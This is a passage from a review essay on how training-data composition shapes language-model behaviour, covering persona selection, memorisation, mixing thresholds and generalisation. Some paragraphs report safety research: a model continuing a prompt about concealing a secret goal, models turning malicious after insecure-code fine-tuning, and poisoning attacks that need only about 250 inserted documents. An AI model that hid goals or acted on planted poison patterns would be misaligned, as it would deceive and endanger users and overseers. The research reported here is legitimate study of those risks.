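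Leading assistants rarely answer entirely in the wrong language when the context is clear. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports that in tests on text in non-Latin scripts, stray Latin characters appeared in 0.35% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% from Qwen3-235B. These figures include responses with a single misplaced word, so the share written entirely in the wrong language must be lower.

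Older or smaller models do worse, as do models working in less familiar languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that models often answered in English when the question was in another language. The researchers corrected this by writing the instructions around the question in the target language. They changed only the context, which suggests the models could produce the right language but the earlier prompts hadn't selected it strongly enough.

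Models answer in the wrong language far more often when the prompt mixes languages. *LinguaMap* (2026) finds that Qwen-3-32B answered well across languages, but its rate of answering in the right language often fell below 10% when prompts mixed languages or contained English distractions. BLOOM, an older multilingual model, answered in the expected language more consistently but scored lower on the tasks. *OLA* (2026) studied users who mix Korean and English within a question and found that some responses started in the right language but switched partway through.

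English's majority share of the training data could explain why a model drifts towards English, but not why it drifts away from it. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) tested five models on English factual questions with one irrelevant foreign sentence inserted. The sentence made some of the models answer in its language, and a standard scoring program marked correct answers wrong because the words didn't match the English key. The models differed sharply on identical inputs, so the effect depends on the model as well as the prompt.

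Two results from later training also fit the conditional account. *CC-Tuning* (2025) compares several ways of fine-tuning multilingual models on questions and answers. Models trained with many pairs in which the question and answer were in different languages often switched away from the prompt's language. The other methods caused no significant language confusion. The methods differ in other respects too, but the pairing of languages seems a more likely cause than the total amount of each. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) trained Qwen2 in English to forget certain information. Qwen2 then gave most of its answers in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, showed no such confusion after the same treatment. The later training changed which language Qwen2 used in a given context, even though its pretraining data had not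 changed.

### The speaker as context

Text also depends on who is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as values, traits and style. Inferring them from the first few lines helps to predict the rest, so next-token training should teach a model to do it. If z stands for the speaker, x for the prompt and y for the answer, then

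p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z), summed over z

*R²A* (2026) calls the first factor persona selection and the second persona realisation. The formula describes behaviour and doesn't require the model to have a separate part for each factor.

Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 toll documents are newspaper columns in which a transport expert answers readers' questions, and that 30 of these columns favour the toll. A prompt that poses a question to a well-informed, helpful expert would select mainly those 40 columns. The ideal answer would then be 75% in favour, based mainly on 4% of the documents.

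Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this idea to AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The selection can begin before post-training. Developers made early assistants by giving a base model a transcript of helpful conversations and letting it continue the assistant's part. The transcript made helpful answers the likely continuation without changing the model.

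If the prompt selects part of what a model learned, the total amount of text about a subject matters less than what the relevant speakers do in that text. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about concealing a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips. Paperclips are a rare subject in any corpus but a stock example in writing about AI systems with dangerous goals. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which more pretraining text about badly behaved AIs made the assistant behave worse.

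Text about humans is also relevant, not just text about AI. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology", as a human author would. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a more direct test. After fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters, models acting as the Assistant showed some of the characters' traits and behaviours, apparently because the characters resembled the Assistant. Counting text about "speakers like this one" therefore requires a measure of resemblance, and there is no agreed measure.

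The context can also select something other than the Assistant. An appendix to *The Persona Selection Model* describes sending Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets. The model replied with many lines of Python code. In a program, that string marks where a user's text goes, so the model seems to have treated the conversation as part of a code file. Longer conversations can shift the selection gradually. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the pattern typical of the Assistant while the model talked to a simulated user in emotional distress.

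Critics object that the theory can explain too many different results. One of its main pieces of evidence is that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express wishes to harm people. Supporters explain this by saying that insecure code is evidence of a malicious author. In the forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter replied that most people who write insecure code are merely careless. Base rates would then predict that the models would not become generally malicious, and supporters could have claimed that result as a success too.

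The dispute depends on how many careless programmers there are for each malicious one, and on how often each group writes the flaw in question. Suppose there are 1,000 careless programmers for every 10 malicious ones, and that the malicious ones include the flaw 90% of the time. If careless programmers include it 10% of the time, 9 of the 109 people who write such code are malicious, or about 8%. If careless programmers include it only 0.1% of the time, 9 out of 10 are malicious. The researchers answered that the flaws in the experiment looked deliberate, which amounts to assuming the second case. The critic disagreed, citing how often ordinary code contains the same flaws. Nobody in the exchange had measured these quantities, and the critic's request for predictions made in advance seems fair.

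*role playing vs self modelling* objects that the Assistant differs from a simulated John F. Kennedy. A simulated Kennedy soon discovers that he can't sign a cheque or phone his wife, whereas the Assistant's description of itself can be largely true. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls persona theory an incomplete account of current and future AI behaviour. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how complete it is.

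Experiments with explicit role-play show that a prompt can select a speaker and still leave much of the model's own behaviour in place. For *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote 480 scenes in which a character couldn't hear or understand something that was said. Characters played by 11 open-weight models used the hidden information at rates about 70 percentage points above a guessing baseline, although most of the models could correctly state what the character perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake.

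In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play the characters of 40 existing stories and compared their choices with those the same models made without a persona. Interviews within the stories confirmed that the characters stayed in role, but the plots still drifted from the originals in one shared direction, towards flatter, cooler stories with unresolved tensions. Counting what a kind of character does in the corpus would therefore only partly predict how a model plays that character.

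### Sampling without a prompt

If a prompt selects part of what the model learned, removing the prompt should restore the proportions of the whole training mixture, at least in an ideal base model. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) states the common form of this expectation, that topics that are frequent in training will tend to be frequent in generated text. Liu and colleagues used freely generated samples to estimate the composition of training data, and those samples support the expectation for broad kinds of text.

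A model's single most likely text is a poor guide to the proportions of its training data. Given only the marker that opens a document, Meta's Llama 3 8B base model wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic question with its answer, and Mistral's base model began a list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Such an output suggests that the data included a certain kind of text, but gives little indication of how much. Formulaic documents are more likely to come out on top because their probability is concentrated on a few wordings, while that of ordinary prose is spread over many. The method can also miss what it is meant to detect. JetMoE produced ordinary C code, even though its developers describe a late stage of training on selected data.

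*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) analyses 256,000 samples from 16 open models, generated from 36 short openings without a topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." The prompts left out the formatting that normally marks a conversation with an assistant. A second model labelled the subject of each text. Programming and mathematics made up 51.7% of the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, compared with 22.7% for Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek. Literature was Llama's most common subject, at 9.1%, and religious text made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's output but less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's.

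These shares can't be treated as estimates of the shares in the training corpus. The 16 models had been through post-training, and their developers have not published the training mixtures needed for a comparison. The openings aren't quite neutral either, since "Let's break this down." is more likely to introduce a worked problem than a poem. Kwon and Zou also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which would reduce rare topics further. The share of samples that collapsed into repetition ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen.

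When Kwon and Zou restored the conversation format, an opening such as "Let's think step by step." mostly got a short reply asking what the user wanted to think through. A few formatting marks were enough to make the model respond as the Assistant. A prompt may also draw on knowledge that a model seldom shows unprompted. Law made up less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's free output, yet Kwon and Zou note that its results on legal tests are not necessarily worse than those of the other model families.

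## Memorisation, repetition and limited capacity

The third assumption was that a model absorbs text in proportion to its share of the training data, so that 800 documents have four times the effect of 200. This would not be true of an ideal learner, because its best prediction in a context doesn't depend on how common the context is. Given the first paragraph of a rare document, it could reproduce the rest as reliably as it could for a common one. Real models retain only a small part of their training text, and which part depends heavily on the exposure count, the number of times a passage or fact appears during training.

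### Reciting a passage and recalling a fact

Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce training text word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it exactly when given the k tokens that precede it in the training data and the software always picks the most likely next token. If the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable. Factual recall does not require exact wording. A model recalls Dante's birthplace if it answers "Florence", even if the question was not in its training data.

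Both are pass-or-fail tests with one right answer, whereas the proportional claim is about how answers divide between alternatives. A model can also pass a memorisation test even if it is unlikely to produce the passage in use. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) counts a 32-token continuation as extractable if its total probability is at least 0.1%. At that threshold, the model would write it about once in a thousand tries, and only when given the right opening.

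Suppose again that 300 of the documents against the toll are copies of one petition. A model might recite the petition when given its first line without opposing the toll any more often when asked an ordinary question. Tests of memorisation bear on the third assumption because they show how exposure to a text affects what a model learns, but they don't measure how often its answers take each side.

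Counting exact copies is also an unreliable way to measure a model's exposure to a text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment on 1,000 passages that a small OLMo 2 model had memorised. Researchers replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy and trained the model again, but the new model still completed over 60% of the passages word for word. Many of the memorised texts were software licences, which exist in many slightly different versions, so the model probably learned from near-copies. A stricter test, which *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls counterfactual memorisation, measures how much a model's predictions for a text change when that text is left out of training. It requires retraining, so few people run it on large models.

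### More exposures, smaller returns

Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models on text from the models' training corpus, The Pile. They sampled equal numbers of passages from narrow ranges of duplicate counts, between 2 and about 900 copies, and checked whether a model given the start of a passage would produce its last 50 tokens. The fraction completed rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies. A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more, and the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. GPT-2, which was trained on different web text, completed about 6%, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so few passages were predictable enough for a model to complete without having been trained on them.

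On a logarithmic curve, going from 200 copies to 800 adds as much as going from 2 to 8, because each doubles the count twice. Under the third assumption, the first increase should add a hundred times as much as the second.

Facts follow a similar curve. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and above 55% when there were about 10,000, so a thousand times as many documents little more than doubled its accuracy. Question difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter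 model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had lost the most documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the recall.

The document count was rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents they had counted, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Researchers can count exposures exactly when the facts are invented. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used invented facts with 360-million-parameter models, whose recall rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Recall grows more slowly in studies of natural text, possibly because those studies also count documents that mention a person without stating the fact.

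Studies of finished models have to rely on proxies for exposure, but they find a similar pattern. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested recall of bibliographic records. Among papers with 90 to 1,248 citations, accuracy was erratic but tended to rise with the count. Above that range, recall was nearly verbatim. *KoAGE* (2026) tested five recent models on newly coined Korean words. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points for each logarithmic unit of mentions in a reference corpus, and by another 3.5 points for each year the word had existed before the model's training cutoff. Mentions in one corpus evidently don't capture all of a model's exposure to a word.

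*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* also cites work that found that memorisation rises more than proportionally with duplication, and that models seldom memorise text that is rarely duplicated. Both findings would fit an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. If so, memorisation is not proportional to repetition at either end of the curve. A model may not learn a fact that appears ten times at all, and it may know a fact that appears 10,000 times no better than one that appears 1,000 times.

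The effect of each exposure also changes during training. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each, which contain no pattern to generalise from. The kth most common string appeared 1/k as often as the most common one. In the 12-layer models, the number of exposures needed to memorise the kth string fell roughly as k^−0.7, up to a limit that depended on model size. The hundredth string therefore needed only about a 25th as many exposures as the first. Because it appeared a hundredth as often, the models took about four times as much training to memorise it as the first, rather than the hundred times as much they would have taken if every string needed the same number of exposures.

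Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to practice, in which memorising the early strings builds internal machinery that makes later ones easier to store. When they replaced all the strings partway through training, the models learned the new set faster than they had learned the first, and the largest one-layer model memorised some new strings after a single presentation. Total capacity was still limited to between half a bit and one bit per parameter. The models used this capacity to memorise strings roughly in order of frequency, and never memorised those beyond a certain rank.

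### Passages seen once

Models also memorise some ordinary text after one exposure. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, whose developers published the exact order of the training data. They gave each model 32 tokens from a training text and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the true one. Repeated exposure increased memorisation, and simple strings, such as repetitive or formulaic ones, needed fewer exposures. They then looked only at complex passages that appeared once, early in training. The models had memorised few of these, but the memories lasted. Some passages seemed to be missing at one checkpoint but reappeared at a later one without further exposure, and adding random noise to the parameters could also recover them.

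This is decent evidence that a model can memorise a passage after a single exposure, though some of the passages may have had near-copies in the training data. Duan and colleagues checked their results after removing passages that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training text. But their two published examples are a chat bot's standard message and a website disclaimer, both of which tend to recur with small changes. The filter would miss a near-copy with a different name every 20 tokens.

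Most studies find that repetition strongly affects memorisation. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* found that models of about 3 billion parameters needed a non-trivial number of repeats to memorise excerpts from books. Larger models need fewer repeats, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

### How much of an ordinary answer is copied

Memorised passages would matter more to the proportional claim if they made up most of a model's answers. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave everyday writing tasks to assistants released in 2024 and searched ten terabytes of web text for matches to what they wrote. On average, between 7% (Gemini 1.5) and 15% (Claude 3 Opus) of an assistant's text belonged to a string of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word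 online. Fifty characters is less than a line of print, and many of the matches were stock phrases. Only about 2.5% of the outputs contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained one of 1,000.

Overlap varied greatly by task. It exceeded 27% for encyclopedia-style prompts, while half of the short stories written for an online forum's prompts had none. News articles about events before a model's training cutoff overlapped almost twice as much as articles about later events, so the models were partly reproducing memorised text, not just common journalistic phrases. Human writing on the same subjects overlapped with the web less, unless it was plagiarised. The web collection ended in March 2022 and left out private sources, so the true overlap with training data is probably higher. Even so, the models composed most of a typical answer from pieces shorter than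 50 characters, and a particular passage's share of the corpus reveals little about such text.

### The same count in a larger corpus

In most of these studies, a passage with more copies also has a larger share of the corpus, so the results don't show whether count or share is responsible. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by inserting the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The texts included book passages, invented biographies and test questions, each inserted between 0 and 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. With the number of copies held fixed, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly every test. The larger corpus also had five times as much other text between copies.

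Forgetting is a plausible reason, because timing mattered too. In runs with a billion parameters, Wei and colleagues placed all the insertions in one quarter of training. The final models did not retain texts inserted in the first quarter, but they memorised texts inserted in the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run. This provides the missing comparison of the same text early in one run and late in another, though only for memorisation and at a small scale. Duan and colleagues found lasting memories, but the findings need not conflict, because they followed the rare passages that survived, while *Hubble* reports averages over everything inserted.

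A model family trained on a larger corpus can memorise a smaller fraction of it but still memorise a comparable or larger number of sequences. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found this in a comparison of several families of open models.

What a model learns from repeated text also depends on the form of that text. After training on the smaller corpus with 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model in *Hubble* could fill in a missing personal detail almost perfectly if the prompt supplied the rest of the biography, but much less accurately if it supplied only the name. At high counts, training on varied paraphrases instead of exact copies improved accuracy on the name-only prompts. Wei and colleagues also inserted some questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, with their answers in a multiple-choice format,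 then tested them in a fill-in-the-blank format. Accuracy on those questions fell as the number of copies rose, which contradicts the monotone claim if correct answers are the property of interest.

### A threshold in the mixing ratio

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* shows the largest gap between count and share. The researchers generated biographies of invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, its sentences had a new order and new wording. A model passed a test item if it completed a prompt such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right answer. The mixing ratio, r, was the fraction of training tokens that came from the biographies. The rest came from educational web pages.

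The main runs trained models with 70 million parameters for 32 billion tokens on mixtures containing 320,000 biographies. The table gives average accuracy over three repetitions of each run. Guessing would score 0.4%.

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

Raising the ratio from 0.1 to 0.25 had almost no effect, but going from 0.3 to 0.45 added about 51 points. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on data that included 1.28 million biographies, jumped more sharply, from near zero at a ratio of 0.3 to 80% at 0.4. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also showed thresholds, in shorter training runs with fewer biographies.

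At a fixed training length, a lower ratio also means that the model sees each biography fewer times, which could explain the failures. The researchers therefore extended the run at a ratio of 0.2 to 512 billion tokens, so that the 70-million-parameter model saw each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy stayed near zero. They also compared runs in which the model saw each biography about 400 times, training longer at lower ratios so that only the amount of web text in between differed. Accuracy was 0.5% at a ratio of 0.2, 39.7% at 0.4 and 87.1% at 0.8.

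Changing the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, made little difference. Doubling it doubles how often a biography appears per update but not per token, so the pattern seems to depend on frequency per token. Changing the learning rate or its schedule didn't remove the pattern either.

### Competition for capacity

The proposed explanation is that a model can store only a limited amount of information, and training pushes it to use that capacity where it reduces the average loss most. The marginal value of capacity is the reduction in loss from one more unit. For a random fact, each unit removes some uncertainty every time the fact comes up, so its marginal value is proportional to the fact's frequency in the training mixture and stays the same until the model has stored the whole fact. For web text, the marginal value falls as the model grows, because the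 first units go to grammar and common words, and later ones go to finer patterns that reduce the loss less.

Suppose a model has four units of capacity and would need two of them to store all the biographies. On pure web text, the first four units would reduce the loss by 10, 6, 4 and 3 points respectively. On pure biographies, each of the two units would reduce it by 10 points. In a mixture where biographies make up a fraction r of the data, the reductions for web text are multiplied by 1 − r and those for biographies by r.

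| Ratio | Savings from web units 1–4 | Saving from each biography unit | Best use of four units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8, 4.8, 3.2, 2.4 | 2 | Four for web text |
| 0.4 | 6, 3.6, 2.4, 1.8 | 4 | Two for each |

At a ratio of 0.2, even the fourth web unit saves more than a biography unit would, so the model learns no biographies. At 0.4, both biography units save more than the third web unit, so the model learns all the biographies. In this example, the model goes from learning none to learning all of them between ratios of about 0.23 and 0.29. The change is abrupt because all the biographies are equally common, so they become worth storing at about the same ratio.

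Training for longer doesn't help because it multiplies the savings on both kinds of text equally. A larger model does help. Suppose it has six units, and the fifth and sixth web units would save 2.2 and 1.8 points on pure web text. At a ratio of 0.2, they save only 1.8 and 1.4 points. A biography unit saves 2 points, so the model now learns all the biographies from the same mixture.

The real 70-million-parameter model probably had enough capacity to store the five random attributes for all 320,000 people. That takes about 46 bits per person, or roughly 15 million bits in total. Published estimates of capacity range from half a bit to a few bits per parameter, and even the lowest would give the model 35 million bits. According to the capacity explanation, the model was using that space for web text.

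The argument also yields a law for how common a fact has to be. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as A × M^−α plus a constant, the marginal value of capacity is the slope of that curve, A × α × M^−(α+1). A fact is worth learning when its frequency exceeds the slope, so

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

To test this, the researchers mixed 10,000 biographies into the training data at widely different frequencies and found the frequency at which each size of model began to fail to learn them. The measured exponent was 1.152, whereas the theory predicted 1.283 from how the loss on web text fell with model size. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer. Using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency, the researchers found a broadly similar relation in base models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, though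 the slope differed between families.

A more surprising prediction is that deleting some of the biographies should increase the number a model learns. If the mixing ratio stays fixed, the remaining biographies fill the same number of tokens, so each one appears more often. The researchers tested this with the 410-million-parameter model at a mixing ratio of 0.2.

| Biographies kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
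| 1,280,000 (all) | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

Removing just under half of the biographies raised the model's recall from almost zero to about 40%. When only a quarter of them (320,000) were kept, accuracy was 23.5%, so if the test covered all the original people, the model could recall facts about nearly everyone who was left. With real Wikipedia biographies, discarding half increased the number of facts learned fourfold. Adding compact versions of the key facts, without raising the overall ratio, increased that number up to twentyfold.

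The theory describes the best possible learner with a given capacity, and real training may fall short of that for reasons other than capacity. But it correctly predicted the direction of several results, and its predicted exponent was close to the measured one. Most explanations of memorisation have not predicted as much. The theory is also compatible with the smooth curves found by Carlini and colleagues and by Kandpal and colleagues. Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, so each could have its own threshold while the average over thousands of them rises gradually.

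### When the count decides

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found nearly the opposite relation. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data to which they had added documents sharing one unusual pattern. The main runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. A hundred of the added documents were not enough, but about 250 had a similar effect at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

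The power law for thresholds partly reconciles this with the biographies. The measured exponent implies that the threshold frequency falls by a factor of about 35 between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, while the corpus grows by a factor of about 22. The number of occurrences needed would therefore fall by a factor of about 1.6, whereas it would rise about 22-fold if the threshold were a fixed share of the corpus. So a share-based theory predicts a roughly constant count when models and corpora grow together.

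That can't be the whole explanation. When Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, the effect still depended mainly on the number of inserted documents. The same was true when they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the inserted documents making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. *Hubble* also held model size fixed, but there dilution weakened memorisation.

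One possible explanation is that the two kinds of content need different amounts of capacity. Hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts need millions of bits, in a model that also has to store what it learns from web text. A single pattern repeated in every inserted document needs very little, so a model could store it and leave almost all its capacity for other content. This is an inference, since neither team compared the two kinds of content in the same models. The experiment with deleted biographies tests part of it by showing that a model learns more from the same share of tokens when they contain fewer separate facts. It doesn't isolate capacity, though, since deletion also made each remaining fact more frequent.

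Learning a single pattern can also be subject to a threshold. The biography researchers took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced the documents about slopes with worked examples of one procedure, calculating the slope between two points. The models learned to solve new problems this way, but only above a certain mixing ratio and a certain model size. The researchers found the same for picking the largest of 30 numbers. A procedure may well need more capacity than the pattern in the inserted documents, but nobody has measured how much either needs.

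A model may learn content only if it is frequent enough for the model to store it and the model sees it enough times, and each experiment may have tested a different one of these conditions. At a ratio of 0.3, where the 70-million-parameter model began to learn, each biography came up about once every 110 million tokens. If the power law holds that far, a 600-million-parameter model could learn a fact that came up once in about 1.3 billion tokens, and a 13-billion-parameter model one that came up once in about 44 billion. The 250 inserted documents came up once every 48 million tokens in the smallest model's corpus and once every billion in the largest's. Both frequencies were well above what the models would need, so only the number of exposures would matter. The 70-million-parameter model with 3,000 exposures to each biography would have had enough exposures, but the biographies were too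 infrequent.

On the same extrapolation, an 8-billion-parameter model would need to see a fact about once every 25 billion tokens. Sixteen copies appear once every 6 billion tokens in the smaller *Hubble* corpus and once every 31 billion in the larger one, so dilution would push them below the threshold. The agreement could be luck, because the calculation extends a law from small models across a hundredfold range of sizes and treats book passages, biographies and repeated patterns as equally hard to learn. A proper test would independently vary the number of exposures, the amount of other text and the number of separate facts in one set of models.

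In the toll example, how each side argues could matter as much as its share of the documents. Suppose the 800 documents against the toll all repeat one objection, that drivers have already paid for the bridge through their taxes, while the 200 in favour each cite a different traffic study. A model could easily learn the objection and that some people support the toll, but retain none of the studies, because each appears only once. If it then had to give reasons, its case for the toll would look weaker than the one in the corpus, even if it still divided its answers 80 to 20.

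## Generalisation beyond what can be counted

The fourth assumption, that only the counted passages affect an answer, fails when a model generalises. Generalisation here means producing output that depends on patterns inferred across passages, so counting the passages on a topic cannot predict it. For example, models readily answer questions about a toll that nobody has written about. Similarly, predicting a model's view of the bridge toll by counting only the documents about that toll would miss any influence from documents about parking fees, road taxes and other bridges.

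### When most of the sums are wrong

Suppose a corpus contains many addition problems, and only 20% of the answers are right. The wrong answers are unrelated slips, so "17 + 25" is followed by 42 in a fifth of cases and by 41, 52, 24 and dozens of other numbers in the rest. The rule of addition is the only pattern that helps to predict answers across different problems. A model that learns this rule can calculate that 4,817 + 2,966 is 7,783, even if that sum never appears in the corpus.

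A model that imitated its training data perfectly and sampled its answers would write the right one only 20% of the time, because it would reproduce the errors too. But its most likely answer would be the right one, 7,783, so it would always be right if the software picked that answer instead of sampling. A model with limited capacity might be right more than 20% of the time even when sampling, because one rule takes less capacity to store than a separate error for every problem.

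A learner would reproduce the errors if they were systematic. Suppose the 80% who get the sum wrong all forget to carry, so they answer 32 for 17 + 25. The correct rule and the false one are both simple, but the false one predicts more of the text, so the learner would apply it to new sums as well.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran a version of this experiment. The main corpus had 5,000 maths problems, each with a correct worked solution and one or more wrong ones. Krestnikov trained small models on it from scratch and compared the probability they assigned to the correct solution with the total probability they assigned to all the wrong ones that the error generator could have written. The table shows the results for models with 86 million parameters.

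| Wrong solutions per problem | Correct share in the data | Correct share of the model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| One, unrelated to other errors | 50% | 59.0% |
| Four, unrelated to other errors | 20% | 36.1% |
| One, following a systematic false rule | 50% | 48.8% |

The figure for four errors comes from a much larger set of problems, on which the figure for one error was 56.3%. When the errors were unrelated, the models favoured correct solutions more often than their share of the data would predict, but not overwhelmingly. Correct solutions had no advantage over systematic errors, and fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When systematic errors outnumbered correct solutions by four to one, the models rated the false solution more likely in 90% of pairs.

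Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on the main corpus. On problems they had not seen, models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters preferred correct solutions 54% to 57% of the time against unrelated errors and about 50% of the time against systematic ones. Krestnikov had expected models to favour correct solutions more strongly as the false rule became more complicated, but a rule with 64 stored constants did about as well against them as one with four. The preference seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error from the problem. These results come from one set of experiments on artificial maths, and the models of up to 86 million parameters never solved the multi-step arithmetic problems when they had to write out the answer. Still, popular misconceptions resemble the systematic errors, since people who share one tend to give the same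 wrong answer.

### Facts follow counts more closely than skills do

For real text, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, developed a way to compare a model's answers with counts of relevant phrases. They take a short phrase from a test question and another from its correct answer, and use a text-similarity model to check that the two are related. In a translation test, for example, "results of the vote" pairs with "resultados de la votación". They then search the training corpus for both phrases and calculate

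P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both / occurrences of the question phrase

Distributional memorisation is the rank correlation between these corpus probabilities and the model's probabilities for the same answer phrases. It is high when both sets of probabilities rank the phrases in a similar order.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and their training corpus, The Pile. The correlation on TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, exceeded 0.35 at the best-fitting phrase length and rose with model size. The correlation on the knowledge questions in the MMLU exam exceeded 0.25 but fell as the models grew. It was not statistically significant for translation or for the school maths problems of GSM8K.

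Wang and colleagues estimated how much individual documents had influenced the test answers, and found the largest effect for TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and the smallest for translation. A likely reason is that a model can't work out a quiz answer from general principles, so it depends on text that links the question to the answer. A translation draws on vocabulary and grammar from many documents and doesn't need any particular pair of phrases. Larger Pythia models also produced more translated phrase pairs that never occurred together in The Pile, their training data.

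Languages with more matching phrase pairs in The Pile got better translations, so counts still predicted translation quality between languages, though not between phrases. The maths result is weaker evidence, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems without extra training. Wang and colleagues treat a low correlation as a sign of generalisation, but a model that can't do the task could also produce a low correlation.

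Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing types of maths question that their models got right at least 80% of the time. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and looked for the pretraining documents that had most affected particular answers. The direct method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare. They instead estimated what would happen if a document x had slightly more weight in training:

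influence of x ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the loss on the document, H is the curvature of the training loss, and −H⁻¹∇L(x) is the estimated shift in the model's parameters. Multiplying by ∇f converts that shift into a change in f, the log-probability of the answer.

For each model, Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. They then checked whether the answer appeared in any of the 500 most influential documents.

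| Questions whose answer appeared in the top 500 | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

A search of only part of the sample found documents containing steps of the solution for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents had little influence. The influential documents tended to show a procedure. For questions about the slope between two points, documents with code or maths for calculating a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different.

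The sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) takes a more direct approach and reports that first training a model on abstract, structured data improves its later training on language, code and maths. Counting documents by subject would miss that data's contribution to the later results.

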